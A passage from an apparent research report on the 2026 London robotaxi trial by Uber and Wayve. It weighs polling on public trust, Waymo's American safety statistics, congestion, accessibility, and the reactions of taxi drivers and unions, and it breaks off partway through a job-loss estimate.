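Other surveys had similar results. The car insurance seller Go.Compare surveyed 2,000 adults in early 2026, and 46% said they would not feel safe in a driverless Uber. *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows* (Huseyin, 2025) covers a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 UK drivers by the data firm Consumer Intelligence. It found that 54% would not use a fully self-driving car, though more than 20% in London would "definitely" try one. Highways News covered BMG Research's March 2026 poll of 1,540 people under the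 headline *Britons 'cautious but curious' about driverless taxis*. A clear majority of those polled wanted government and regulators to act before the services grew.

Women are probably more wary than men on average, though the polls disagree. Men were more willing than women in the Assembly's poll and more trusting in HPI's, but Covertime found 50% of women open to a driverless taxi and only 31% of men. Some women may prefer a car with no stranger in it. However, Covertime questioned only licensed drivers, and its single press release is weak evidence against the larger patterns in the other two polls.

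City dwellers elsewhere in Europe seem less decided than Londoners. In *City dwellers are ambivalent about robotaxis*, Moran (2026) reports that polling in several countries for the campaign group Clean Cities found strong support for public transport but no settled view of autonomous vehicles.

### Why enthusiasm and distrust can both be real

The people on Uber's list chose to sign up after seeing an offer in an app they already had, whereas a pollster tries to reach everyone, including people who never take taxis. Taken at face value, the Assembly's poll suggests that the 7% of Londoners who were "very likely" to ride would be nearly half a million adults, more than three times the number of sign-ups. Uber could therefore fill its list several times over even though most Londoners say they would not ride in the cars.

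Supporting robotaxis is also different from being willing to ride in one. A Londoner might oppose them because of their possible effect on drivers' jobs but still take one on a rainy night. In the Assembly's poll, 29% supported the cars and 29% expected to use them, but the published totals don't show how many people were in both groups.

The larger difference is that the polls asked about driverless cars, while the London service has always had a safety driver. When YouGov asked people to choose between a driverless taxi and one with a human driver, 85% chose the human. Wayve's passengers don't have to choose, because they get both. London Loves Business' *Driverless taxis face public trust hurdle as London trials expand* reported that in a June 2026 survey for the motor-finance company Startline, a third of people said they would prefer a human operator to be present in case something went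 wrong. Wayve's cars already meet that preference. The safety driver also partly addresses Londoners' most common concern, unexpected situations, as the van doors showed.

For this reason, the polls probably understate how many people would accept the present service. Even if a supervised service became popular, that would be weak evidence that its passengers would ride with nobody at the wheel.

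Having a safety driver aboard also takes away some of the appeal. Eastern Eye's *Uber Robotaxis Cost the Same as Normal London Rides* (2026) asked on launch day what passengers gain from the self-driving option when it costs the same and still has a driver. For now, curiosity seems to be the main reason to choose it. In Startline's survey, 15% valued a cab driver's local advice and 11% enjoyed the conversation. But Uber asks passengers to keep talk with the safety driver to a minimum, so they get little company and still don't have the car to themselves.

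*We'll Try Driverless Taxis Before We Trust Them*, from The Harris Poll UK, offers another way to reconcile the findings. In its survey, 49% expected driverless taxis to be less safe than human-driven ones and 28% expected them to be safer, yet 40% would consider using one in a city. It concludes that many people will ride before they trust the technology, and that first experiences will matter a great deal. YouGov's figures fit the first conclusion, since twice as many people would be comfortable in the taxis in good weather as trusted them. The second is a prediction, and Uber's Sarfraz Maredia made a similar one when he told The New York Times, in a report The Irish Times carried, that public acceptance would depend on "proving that it's safe and proving that it's reliable".

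In a car-leasing company's comparison of London surveys, the share of people who would feel very safe in driverless cars rose from 2% in 2020 to 10% in 2024, but the share who would feel very unsafe also rose, from 23% to 26%. Highways News reported the comparison under the headline *Survey suggests fivefold increase in Londoners feeling "very safe" in driverless cars*, which mentions only the first increase.

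Very few of the people in any of these polls had been in a self-driving car. In March 2026 the research firm Quadrangle and the news site Cars Of The Future asked 1,000 UK residents whether they had ridden in one, and 11.5% said yes. After follow-up questions about where and in what vehicle, the figure fell to 6% (Moran, 2026, *I have been in a driverless car… probably!*). All the polls here with a known date came before 3 September, so they can't show whether the London launch changed anyone's mind.

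## Whether the cars are safe and useful on London's streets

Londoners' commonest worries about robotaxis are about safety, and the companies answer them mainly with crash statistics from American cities. For those statistics to reassure someone about a driverless Wayve car in London, three things have to be true:

1. Robotaxis in American cities crash less often than human drivers.
2. Cars that manage this in America would also manage it in London.
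3. Wayve's cars would do about as well as Waymo's, which supply most of the American evidence.

Robotaxis have a strong safety record in America, but the evidence that it would carry over to London is weaker, and there is hardly any for Wayve. For now a safety driver watches every London trip, so the question of safety matters most for the driverless service that Uber and Wayve hope to run later.

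### The American crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. By this comparison, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, inside or outside the car, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death (about three, where human drivers would have had about 58). Waymo has not driven far enough to measure deaths separately.

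Waymo has an interest in the answer, but three researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar one. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) had to account for a difference in reporting. American regulators used to make robotaxi companies report almost any contact, even a scraped undercarriage, while people often don't report a dented bumper. The 1,692 company reports from 2021–2024 covered 977 separate incidents. The researchers dropped those that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes or happened while a person was driving, which left 736. They read the written account of each and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have told the police, ignoring the cost of the cars' delicate sensors.

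The researchers judged that 22% of the crashes might have been reported to the police, including 64 crashes of Waymo cars with no driver. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, Smart Cities Dive reported. Judging which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude about 140 of Waymo's driverless crashes for the true rate to be as high as the human one.

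The two methods agree fairly well except in San Francisco and Austin. The table's last column comes from IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), and the rest comes from Waymo's figures to June 2026.

| City | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo cars | Same, human drivers | Difference in injury crashes | Difference in police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
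| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer | 4% more (small sample) |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer | not studied |

San Francisco is the most relevant of these cities to London because it is the densest. Waymo reports its biggest improvement there, while the IIHS found a much smaller one than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the IIHS figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. The gap is probably also due to the different benchmarks, since the IIHS took human crashes from the whole urban area, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use, which tend to be busier and more dangerous. The injury figures are probably the better guide to harm, because injuries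 are harder to overlook than dents. Still, the IIHS's 35% is a good reason not to assume that 90% is normal for a dense city.

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead compares types of crash, which requires no mileage data and so can include every company. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each made up a much smaller share of robotaxi crashes than of human drivers' crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, robotaxis hit somebody else about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal.

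Jang also notes that robotaxis often drive empty, with nobody inside to injure, which is a reason to discount the injury figures somewhat. About 28% of the driverless crashes in this comparison injured someone, against 66% of the human ones, but the driverless figure rises to 44% if the car had passengers. Empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in severity. They can't explain the whole safety record, though, because Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, and Waymo points out that airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard.

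### The "competent and careful" driver

These studies mostly compare robotaxis with the average driver, and the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA called that standard "way too low". Britain's permit rules set a higher standard, the "competent and careful human driver".

Crash statistics can't easily show whether a car meets the British standard, because nobody records how many miles competent and careful people drive, so their crash rate is unknown. Waymo judges how well its cars avoid collisions by comparing them with a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard, but it can't turn the model into a crash rate for the same reason. The nearest substitute is a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from recent model years, which have better safety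 equipment than older ones. Not all owners of newer cars drive carefully, but the gap is so wide that Waymo's cars would probably have fewer injury claims than the careful drivers too, at least in the cities studied.

Wayve's argument to the London Assembly Transport Committee was weaker. Newham Citizen's *Taxi drivers disrupt London Assembly inquiry into autonomous vehicles* reports that Sarah Gates, a Wayve vice-president, told the committee's hearing on 24 June that the company believes its vehicles go "far beyond" the required standard. She argued that tiredness, emotion, distraction or intoxication contributes to over 88% of accidents, and that the vehicles will never suffer from any of these. The industry body techUK (2026) used the same percentage for collisions that involve human error, which is a broader category. Many human errors are simple misjudgements of speed or distance, which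 software can also make. A competent and careful driver is also already sober and awake, so being sober and awake isn't enough for a car to meet that standard.

### From San Francisco to London

Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, was the best-placed critic to give evidence. The London Assembly reported in October that he questioned the companies' safety claims, and the Committee was "unconvinced" that results from American cities would necessarily hold on London's roads. According to Wolmar, Tumlin complained mostly about congestion caused by over-cautious cars stopping in the road, and about how the cars behave around emergency vehicles. These complaints are compatible with the crash statistics, which don't count a car that blocks an ambulance without hitting it.

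Wolmar calls the safety claims "flimsy in the extreme", which is too harsh on the American studies, but he is right that they leave out the effect of passengers switching from public transport. Those passengers are more likely to be in a crash than before, however well the car drives. Waymo answers that its cars would have to increase total traffic by over 80% before they caused more crashes overall, but this doesn't follow. If a robotaxi replaces a car trip, an 82% lower injury rate means it could drive more than five times as far and still cause no more injury crashes. But if it replaces a Tube trip, every crash it has is an extra one. The effect on safety therefore depends on how London's passengers would otherwise have travelled, which American crash rates don't measure.

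Wayve promotes London as an unusually hard place to drive. Kaity Fischer, the vice-president who said that London had 20 times San Francisco's roadworks, told AFP in eNCA's *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London* that it also has "10 times the amount of vulnerable road users", meaning people such as pedestrians and cyclists. If these figures are totals, they largely reflect the size of London, which has around 11 times San Francisco's population and 13 times its area. London would then have slightly fewer vulnerable road users per resident than San Francisco, and about one and a half times as many roadworks per square mile. Fischer may have meant something else, such as encounters per mile driven, but she doesn't specify this in the quotation.

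London's difficulties are real even if nobody has measured them well:

- **Roadworks.** They move lanes and hide markings, and experience elsewhere is not a guarantee. Waymo had to recall nearly 4,000 cars in America after several drove into closed-off highway construction areas, eNCA reported.
- **Narrow streets.** Many have parked cars on both sides and room for one vehicle between them, so drivers have to negotiate by flashing their lights, pulling in or reversing.
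- **Pedestrians.** Britain has no general jaywalking offence, and people may lawfully cross most roads wherever they like. Wolmar describes a "Holborn problem", after the Underground station where crowds cross the road all day. He thinks a cautious car would never get through.
- **Cyclists.** Tom Bogdanowicz of the London Cycling Campaign told the June hearing that the cars must understand that they can't drive directly into a cycle lane. He wants that settled before the cars are in full use.

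A human driver gets through the Holborn crowd by creeping forward until people let the car pass. Wayve's software learns from recorded driving, so it could in principle learn to do the same, while a more cautious system would wait. But it would have to creep forward enough to get through without hitting anyone. Wolmar also expects pedestrians to play pranks on the cars once they discover that the cars always give way.

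Waymo's Ben Loewenstein answered the cyclists' concerns with company data showing 86% fewer crashes that injured a cyclist. This is good evidence about collisions with the cars themselves, but Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its vehicle. If one of its cars stopped in a cycle lane and a cyclist swerved round it into the path of a bus, the crash would not be counted. The comparison is fair because the same rule applies to human-driven cars, but it can't settle Bogdanowicz's question.

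Supporters can reasonably reply that London's difficulty is a familiar excuse. O'Malley (2026), in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style car-centric*, argues that central San Francisco is also dense, complicated and full of bikes and pedestrians, and that Wayve has already shown that autonomous cars can drive in London. He is right, and the press rides through Westminster support his point. But this evidence doesn't show that the cars drive more safely there than a careful human.

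The percentage improvement over human drivers may be smaller in London even if the cars drive just as well there. In the five cities in the table, Waymo's injury-crash rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 to 6.71, so the improvement depends heavily on how often local drivers crash. Britain has well under half as many road deaths per mile driven as the United States, so a robotaxi has less room to improve on human drivers there.

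### From Waymo to Wayve

Teoh and colleagues limit their results to the driverless vehicles they studied, and the crash rates all come from Waymo. According to Quartz (2026), analysts consider the American data limited because Waymo's cars drive only on roads mapped in advance. Wayve's approach is meant to work without such maps, and its London cars carry different sensors. Wayve's cars may be just as safe or safer, but Waymo's record can't establish that.

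Robotaxis also vary a good deal in safety. A test car from Uber's former programme to develop its own self-driving software killed a pedestrian in 2018. A car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues note that the two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both programmes.

Wayve's main evidence of its own is that it has "never had a serious incident in the UK", as Gates told the hearing, where it has operated since 2018. This is some evidence of safety, but it is hard to judge how much without knowing how many miles the cars drove. In Waymo's American benchmark, an average human driver has a crash causing serious injury or death about once every five million miles. If all 15 cars that TfL approved for London drove 100 miles a day (a guess), they would take about nine years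 to cover that distance. Even if they were only as safe as an average driver, they would probably finish the year-long trial without such a crash. Wayve's test cars also had safety drivers, who may have prevented crashes that the software would have caused.

In a supervised service, safety depends on both the software and the human. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising partial automation wears down people's attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. It was discussing ordinary cars with driver assistance. Wayve's trained drivers should do better, but the Uber car that killed someone in 2018 also had a safety driver.

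Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick's engineering group WMG, thinks supervised rides are the right way to begin. "No one should simply arrive in London and deploy autonomous technology," he told the Committee in June, and he repeated the point on launch day in University of Warwick's *WMG Professor welcomes Wayve-Uber announcement on autonomous rides* (2026). He argues that people can regulate only what they understand, and that they come to understand a system like this by using it on real streets. A safety driver lets the operator learn London's peculiarities while protecting passengers and pedestrians from its mistakes.

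This is a convincing argument for the September launch, but it doesn't settle when the driver should leave, and it works only if regulators learn along with the companies. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science policy at University College London, told the Committee that companies should not "mark their own homework" and should have to disclose near-misses as well as crashes (Visavadia, 2026, *Driverless taxis could make London's congestion crisis worse*). Nick Reed, a transport consultant who advises the Department for Transport on science, complained at the same hearing of a "massive asymmetry" between what companies and regulators know. American experience supports them both. The United States made companies report crashes but not miles driven, so only Waymo's safety can be checked.

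If the cars really are safer than human drivers, introducing them slowly also does harm. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than humans would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. The argument is somewhat persuasive in Phoenix, but applying it to London assumes that the cars are safer than human drivers there, which Khastgir wants to find out.

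### Incidents, ambulances and passengers in trouble

The London incidents that have received the most attention so far involved test cars, and they reveal little about the software. On 27 June a Waymo car turning off the Old Kent Road hit a motorcyclist, and a photograph of the scene persuaded many people online that self-driving cars were dangerous. Waymo told O'Malley that one of its staff had been driving manually at the time. He understands that the employee had switched off the software while the car was stopped in traffic and then pulled out. The motorcyclist was able to walk and declined an ambulance. O'Malley fairly treats the crash as another example of the danger of human drivers, but it has some relevance to the safety of supervised services, because they all involve handovers between software and people.

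Jaffer (2026) reports in *Norway offers lessons for London on self driving taxis* that another Waymo car "veered into an active crime scene" in Harlesden, north-west London, but does not make clear whether a person or the software was driving. Wolmar mentions a London incident with ambulances but gives no details.

The best-documented events on Uber's service are the two takeovers that reporters described in launch week, one near Big Ben and one beside the parked van. Neither report mentions a collision. Stilgoe wants companies to disclose events like these, which the public knows about only because journalists were in the car. The 24-hour reporting duty doesn't apply to Uber's service because it has no national permit, although TfL may have set its own reporting terms.

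Hesitation is probably the best-supported complaint about how self-driving cars behave. While cycling, Wolmar passed a test car that had stopped in the middle of a one-way street, apparently unable to determine whether a car being parked was in its way. Steve McNamara, head of London's taxi association, told AFP that the cars wait for a completely clear road, and that in parts of London one "would be sitting there until Christmas Day". Neither man is neutral, since McNamara's members compete with robotaxis and Wolmar has written a book against them. However, the Committee also heard about hesitant vehicles and unexpected manoeuvres that caused risk.

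American crash data are partly consistent with this. Jang found that when vehicles travelling in the same direction sideswiped each other, the robotaxi was stationary 65% of the time, against 6% for human-driven cars in the same position. The robotaxis may have stopped somewhere awkward, or they may have responded sensibly to someone drifting into their lane. But hesitant braking doesn't seem to cause many rear-end crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones.

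A stopped robotaxi is a more serious problem when it blocks an emergency vehicle. The National (2026) reported that American robotaxis had got stuck, blocking emergency vehicles, and had also stopped working after someone put a bollard on the bonnet or a passenger left a door open. In March Mark Rowley, the commissioner of the Metropolitan Police, visited Waymo in San Francisco, partly for reassurance that its cars would move aside for blue lights. The Committee nevertheless heard in its inquiry of "disjointed interactions with emergency services". A human driver who blocks an ambulance will usually respond to a shout or a wave, but if the car has no driver, the crew may have to wait for the software or someone in a control room to interpret their signals.

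Having no driver also matters if something goes wrong inside the car. The Committee heard no convincing plan to protect a passenger facing assault, a medical emergency or coercion. A driver might notice that one passenger had forced another into the car, or that someone had passed out, and could go straight to a hospital or call the police. Staff watching through a camera could do some of this, but only if they were watching at the right moment. But some passengers see the driver as the risk. The National reported the view that women finishing work at night would value a ride without a stranger, and that many American nurses prefer Waymo for this reason. Both concerns are reasonable. The current London service has a safety driver in front, so passengers have someone to help them but still ride with a stranger.

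### Whether London needs them

Thomas Ableman, a former director of strategy and innovation at TfL, thinks arguments about safety have taken up too much of the debate. "Our starting question is always, are these safe?" he told the Committee on 9 June, according to Visavadia's report. He worries that this distracts people from asking whether the cars are useful. Perfectly safe robotaxis could still be bad for London if they filled the streets with traffic.

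The Committee largely took his advice. According to *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* (Wright, 2026), the Committee concluded in its October report that it had not yet heard enough evidence that London should welcome these services. It wanted the city to start with its transport problems and then consider whether the technology could solve any of them.

The Mayor's existing transport strategy aims for 80% of London trips to be on foot, by cycle or by public transport, and for traffic to fall by 10 to 15%. The companies' opponents want robotaxis judged against these goals, and so does BusinessLDN (2026), which represents London employers. It told the inquiry that the services should support the Mayor's targets for how people travel, use scarce road space efficiently and connect with public transport.

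A door-to-door robotaxi trip does nothing for the 80% target if it replaces a minicab trip, and works against it if it replaces a bus trip. A robotaxi could help meet the target by taking someone to a station when they would otherwise have driven all the way, though Uber's present service makes no special provision for such trips. Some households might also give up a car if they could use robotaxis, and make more of their other journeys on foot or by train.

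### Empty miles

The traffic target is harder to meet because robotaxis also drive empty, or "deadhead", on the way to the next pickup, back to a depot or between busy areas. Ableman said London was trying to reduce the number of cars with one person in them, and doubted that "adding a fleet of zero occupancy" would help.

Jang's crash data give a rough idea of how much driverless cars travel empty. In 52% of the American crashes involving them, no passenger was aboard. If the cars crash about as often per mile when empty as when carrying passengers, roughly half of their miles were empty. A three-mile ride would then put about six miles of traffic on the road, twice as much as if the passenger had driven their own car. The true share may be lower for a mature service, since some of those miles were tests. Ordinary minicabs also drive around between jobs, but their drivers have to be paid,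 which limits how long they will circulate for little return, while a driverless car could keep circling for just the cost of electricity and wear.

With at most 15 cars, Uber's service has no measurable effect on London's traffic. Ableman said the city has "more time than we think", because the technology is still too expensive to deploy in large numbers. He fears that once it is cheap, operators would add cars without having to find drivers and send them to the busiest places, where the fares are. That would slow down buses, which would lead more people to drive and make the streets even worse. The Committee wants operators to have to monitor the miles their cars drive without passengers, which would at least show whether this was starting to happen.

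O'Malley accepts that congestion is a problem to solve but thinks Britain can have self-driving cars without American-style car dependence. Ableman doesn't really disagree, and described a future with clear, public-transport-led rules as potentially "transformative for outer London". They differ more in how confident they are that anyone will make the rules in time.

### Disabled and older passengers

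Supporters often say that driverless cars will help people who can't drive. techUK argued that the cars could give older and disabled Londoners more independence and reliable door-to-door travel to work, hospitals and colleges. The cars could well do this for a blind person who can walk to the kerb and find the car, although ordinary minicabs already offer the same trip with a driver who can help. The case for driverless cars is stronger if removing the driver eventually makes rides much cheaper, which hasn't happened in London.

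None of the cars on trial is wheelchair accessible, according to the Committee, whereas London's black cabs all have to take wheelchairs. The companies also propose to run the cars later with no driver to help older or disabled passengers get in. Uber's service can carry a folded wheelchair in the boot because the safety driver is there to lift it. Removing that driver would make the service less accessible unless the companies also changed the vehicle or sent someone to help.

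Some disabled campaigners see the project as a distraction. *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'* (Giles, 2026) reports their concerns about safety and access, and their view that accessible public transport is the greater need. Robotaxi companies are spending their own money, so stopping them wouldn't pay for lifts in Tube stations. But road space and officials' time are limited, and if a city comes to rely on robotaxis for disabled passengers, officials might feel less pressure to make its stations accessible.

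### The Oslo alternative

Ableman prefers Oslo's model, where trials began in 2019. The cars there carry the livery of Ruter, the public transport body, and take people from poorly served areas to rail and bus hubs. He would like TfL to decide where self-driving vehicles could be useful and then pay operators to run them there. Keith Prince, a Conservative Assembly member, suggested trials in Havering and Redbridge, outer boroughs where residents often struggle to get from one suburb to another.

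Such a service would fit the Mayor's targets far better than robotaxis competing for passengers in Westminster. But low demand is usually why a place has few buses, so a private company has little reason to go there and TfL would probably have to subsidise the rides. Neither Jaffer nor Visavadia reports how many passengers Oslo's vehicles carry or what each trip costs, and London would need both numbers to judge whether the model is worth copying. An ordinary minibus might be cheaper for some years.

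On 3 December 2026, the London Assembly called for that sort of work, asking the Mayor and TfL to research a model led by public transport (*Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026). This followed the Committee's recommendation in October that TfL start looking at longer-term uses of the technology. The Assembly can't compel the Mayor to do the research. Meanwhile, the companies are preparing ordinary commercial robotaxi services.

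## How black-cab and minicab drivers responded

London's black-cab drivers mostly mocked the robotaxis, while minicab drivers' unions tried to stop them or slow them down. Minicab drivers have more to lose. Uber offers Wayve cars to passengers who request an ordinary Uber, at the same price, so each robotaxi trip is one that another minicab driver on the app would probably have had. A black-cab driver loses a fare only if the passenger might otherwise have taken a black cab, and passengers can't hail a Wayve car from the kerb.

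### "A solution looking for a problem"

Steve McNamara, general secretary of the Licensed Taxi Drivers' Association, which represents black-cab drivers, hardly changed his view of robotaxis in the year before the launch. *It's 'a gimmick'* (Foot, 2025) reported that when Waymo announced its London plans in October 2025, he said the trade was not worried and called the service "a novelty". He explained why that autumn in an article covered by TaxiPoint's *Will it work?* (2025), arguing that London "is nothing like any city in the United States". He said that the city has no grid, and that even if a satnav can plot a route, the traffic and the behaviour of people in the road would expose the software's limits.

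By February 2026 he was calling self-driving taxis "a solution looking for a problem". He doubted they would have any advantage on London's roads and wondered how they would deal with so many people stepping out in front of them, according to Chan (2026) in *Self-driving taxis hit London, a city with such complex streets*.

*U Londonu je počeo rat protiv robotaksija* ("The war against robotaxis has begun in London"; Matanović, 2026), a Croatian article that draws on the Financial Times, appeared on 21 August. Its headline included a blunter forecast that the cars won't move and will be stuck until Christmas. The headline doesn't name the speaker, but it was almost certainly McNamara, who made the same joke to AFP.

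McNamara claims that the cars can't cope with London and that Londoners have no use for them. The first claim looks weaker since the launch, because Wayve's cars drove several reporters through Westminster, though safety drivers had to take over at least twice. His doubts about their usefulness have held up better, because the supervised service gives passengers little that an ordinary Uber doesn't. That would change if driverless rides became much cheaper.

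Other cabbies seem to have been similarly relaxed. In August, Londonist's *Robotaxis* reported McNamara's view that drivers were more sceptical than afraid. One cabbie said that comparing robotaxis with black cabs was "like comparing a hotdog vendor to Gordon Ramsay".

In launch week, Phil Farrelly, whose cab was parked outside Westminster Abbey, gave The New York Times a more specific reason, in the report carried by The Irish Times. He said that two weeks earlier he had turned into a traffic jam near Tower Bridge, where two self-driving cars had come face to face on a one-lane road and neither could get out until the safety drivers took over. He thought the technology would probably work in some bigger American cities, "but I just can't see it in London".

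This is one driver's account, and it doesn't identify the company or explain how Farrelly knew what had started the jam. It is still useful because it describes a specific failure that a regulator could ask about. The safety drivers cleared the road by driving the cars themselves. In a driverless pilot, control-room staff may guide a car but not drive it, so the software would have to reverse the car.

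Black-cab drivers also argue that their service is hard to copy. TaxiPoint reported that the trade's representatives cite the Knowledge, wheelchair access and personal service. Frank O'Beirne, a cabbie for 14 years, told Chan that he had taken two blind passengers to Leicester Square, parked at a cab rank and walked them across the street to their restaurant. It was below a casino, and he was sure they would never have found it alone.

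Kevin Vincent, who directs a self-driving car research centre at Coventry University, partly agreed. He told Chan that visitors would still want a driver who knows the area and can answer questions, and that robotaxis might suit a niche, such as villages that have lost their buses.

These are convincing reasons to think that some black cabs will survive, but not that there will be as many as now. Most passengers on most trips don't need to be walked to the door. Besides picking up street hails, some cabbies take bookings through Freenow, a taxi app that hopes to offer Baidu's robotaxis in London. Those cabbies could end up competing with a robotaxi for the same customer.

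The trade has some support in Parliament. After the launch, the MP Rosie Duffield asked why London needed driverless cars when its skilled cabbies were "being steadily pushed out", TaxiPoint reported.

### What the minicab unions want

On 8 June, the day Uber opened its interest list, the GMB union was holding its annual congress in Blackpool. Delegates heard that more than 300,000 private hire drivers' jobs were at risk from automated vehicles, according to Morning Star's *More than 300,000 jobs at risk from robotaxis launching this summer* (2026). In the trade press, PHTM's *Uber and Wayve to launch driverless cabs in London this summer* (2026) made this sound more definite, reporting that the delegates warned that robotaxis "could wipe out up to 300,000 driver livelihoods".

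GMB's figure of 300,000 is probably the number of drivers who could be affected, not a forecast of job losses. IWGB's petition *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars* (2026) gives the same number for all drivers working in the UK. Visavadia puts the total number of licensed taxi and private hire drivers at more than 380,000. GMB's warning therefore covers most of the workforce, but neither report of the congress gives a date or a fleet size at which the jobs would be lost.

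Ali Haydor, a minicab driver and GMB delegate, told the congress that companies present driverless taxis as progress and asked, "but progress for whom?" He accepted that technology would continue to develop, but objected to workers carrying all the risks while companies took the rewards.

The GMB union wants the government to manage the change. When TfL licensed the Wayve cars in August, GMB regional organiser Matthew Wright called the decision "a worrying development". He asked how drivers would be helped into other work, and how society would cope with lost tax revenue and higher unemployment (Parker-Dean, 2026, *Self-driving 'robotaxis' in London 'worrying development'*).

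On 15 July the App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU) called for a pause, asking Andy Burnham, who was about to become prime minister, to block the use of Londoners as "guinea pigs". Morning Star's *Taxi drivers' union calls on Burnham to halt driverless car trials* quoted the union's general secretary, Cristina-Georgiana Ioanitescu, who wanted independent evidence that any commercial self-driving car was safer than a professional driver, and open reporting of incidents and near misses, before it carried passengers. The union had already complained to the London Assembly Transport Committee about a lack of transparency in how companies report incidents. Uber carried its first robotaxi passengers seven weeks after the appeal. Burnham had still not taken a public position on the cars by then, according to The Irish Times.

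IWGB, which also organises minicab drivers, wants to stop the cars altogether. In its petition to the Mayor, Sadiq Khan, it tells supporters that he and Andy Lord, who runs TfL, "have the power to say no". That is true of driverless services, which need TfL's consent, but TfL had already licensed the supervised cars. IWGB says Uber has committed £10 billion to driverless cars while its drivers often earn less than the minimum wage after costs. It also wants Khan to follow New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who it says stopped the rollout there.

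The Committee heard the same worries during its inquiry. Its chair, Caroline Russell, wrote in the London Assembly's October report that private hire drivers "told us they are desperately worried for their livelihoods".

Protests have been small. PHTM mentioned some in London by early June, and Newham Citizen reported that taxi drivers disrupted the Committee's hearing on 24 June. No drivers' group appears to have gone to court over the robotaxis. Matanović mentions a £250 million claim by black-cab drivers against Uber, but it concerns an older dispute.

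Drivers may still have more influence than the size of the protests suggests. In February, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, cut back plans to allow robotaxis outside New York City after taxi drivers objected. Shihao Fu, an analyst at the market-research firm IDTechEx, told The New York Times that politics can affect how quickly robotaxis are deployed "even if the technology is ready".

### How robotaxis could cost minicab drivers their jobs

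In their public statements, the unions said more about how many jobs are at risk than about how drivers would lose them. Their argument depends on four premises: operators remove the safety driver, a robotaxi then costs less to run than a minicab with a human driver, fleets grow large, and demand doesn't grow enough to make up for the trips that robotaxis take. In December 2026, London's robotaxis still had safety drivers, the fleet was tiny, and there was no sign that the cars were cheaper to run. Nobody could yet test what would happen to demand.

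Each Wayve car still had a safety driver in November, according to EconoTimes, so the service takes almost no driving work from the trade as a whole. It moves a few trips from drivers in their own cars to drivers in Uber's cars.

A supervised robotaxi almost certainly costs more to run than an ordinary Uber, because it needs a driver as well as sensors and computers. Removing the driver would save a wage, but most Uber drivers also supply their own cars and pay to charge, clean and repair them. Uber has to cover those costs for the Wayve cars, and will later have to pay control-room staff too. If IWGB is right that many drivers earn less than the minimum wage after costs, there is less labour cost to save, and robotaxis will take longer to undercut them.

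American prices aren't enough to predict how robotaxis will affect London's drivers. Chan reported that Waymo said its London fares would be in line with the market, but that it can often "demand more premium pricing". High fares would limit how many passengers switch. But an operator that charges high fares and keeps its running costs low has a strong reason to buy more cars.

TfL has approved at most 15 Wayve cars. Waymo tried to calm fears that it would flood London with cars by pointing out that it had operated only 1,000 in San Francisco since starting full service there in 2024. That might not reassure minicab drivers, because London has about 11 times San Francisco's population and would have about 11,000 Waymo cars at the same number per resident.

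**Demand.** The companies mostly dispute this premise. TaxiPoint reported that O'Gorman, speaking for Freenow, told the trade that self-driving cars are "helping to grow the pie" and predicted a "hybrid network" in which human drivers handle extreme weather and passengers who need physical help. But total demand could grow while human drivers get less work. If Londoners took 120 trips instead of 100 and robotaxis made 40 of them, human drivers would be left with 80.

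Human drivers gain only if robotaxis bring them more trips than they take away. That could happen if robotaxis led households to give up their cars and book ordinary minicabs for awkward journeys. But if cheap fares attract the new passengers, most of them will presumably choose robotaxis.

If all four premises held, drivers would wait longer between bookings and earn less, and some would quit, but few would get a redundancy notice. GMB's congress seems to have understood this, since it asked for protection against lower earnings as well as lost jobs.

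### From 15 cars to 1,000

Fifteen cars are equal to about 0.03% of the number of drivers on Uber's London app, which Kersley put at 45,000. That count may be out of date, because City AM's *Robotaxis are coming* says 45,000 drivers worked regularly on Uber before licensing rules changed in 2022. ADCU counts more than 105,000 licensed minicab drivers in London, and 15 cars are equal to about 0.01% of that number.

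Comparing cars with drivers understates what a driverless car could do, because it can keep working while a driver sleeps. A rough calculation for a larger fleet needs some assumptions, all of them guesses:

- There are 1,000 cars with nobody in the driver's seat.
- Each does as much work in a day as a human driver would do in two or three eight-hour shifts, seven days a week.
- A full-time driver works five shifts a week.
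- Every passenger would otherwise have taken a minicab, so there is no new demand.

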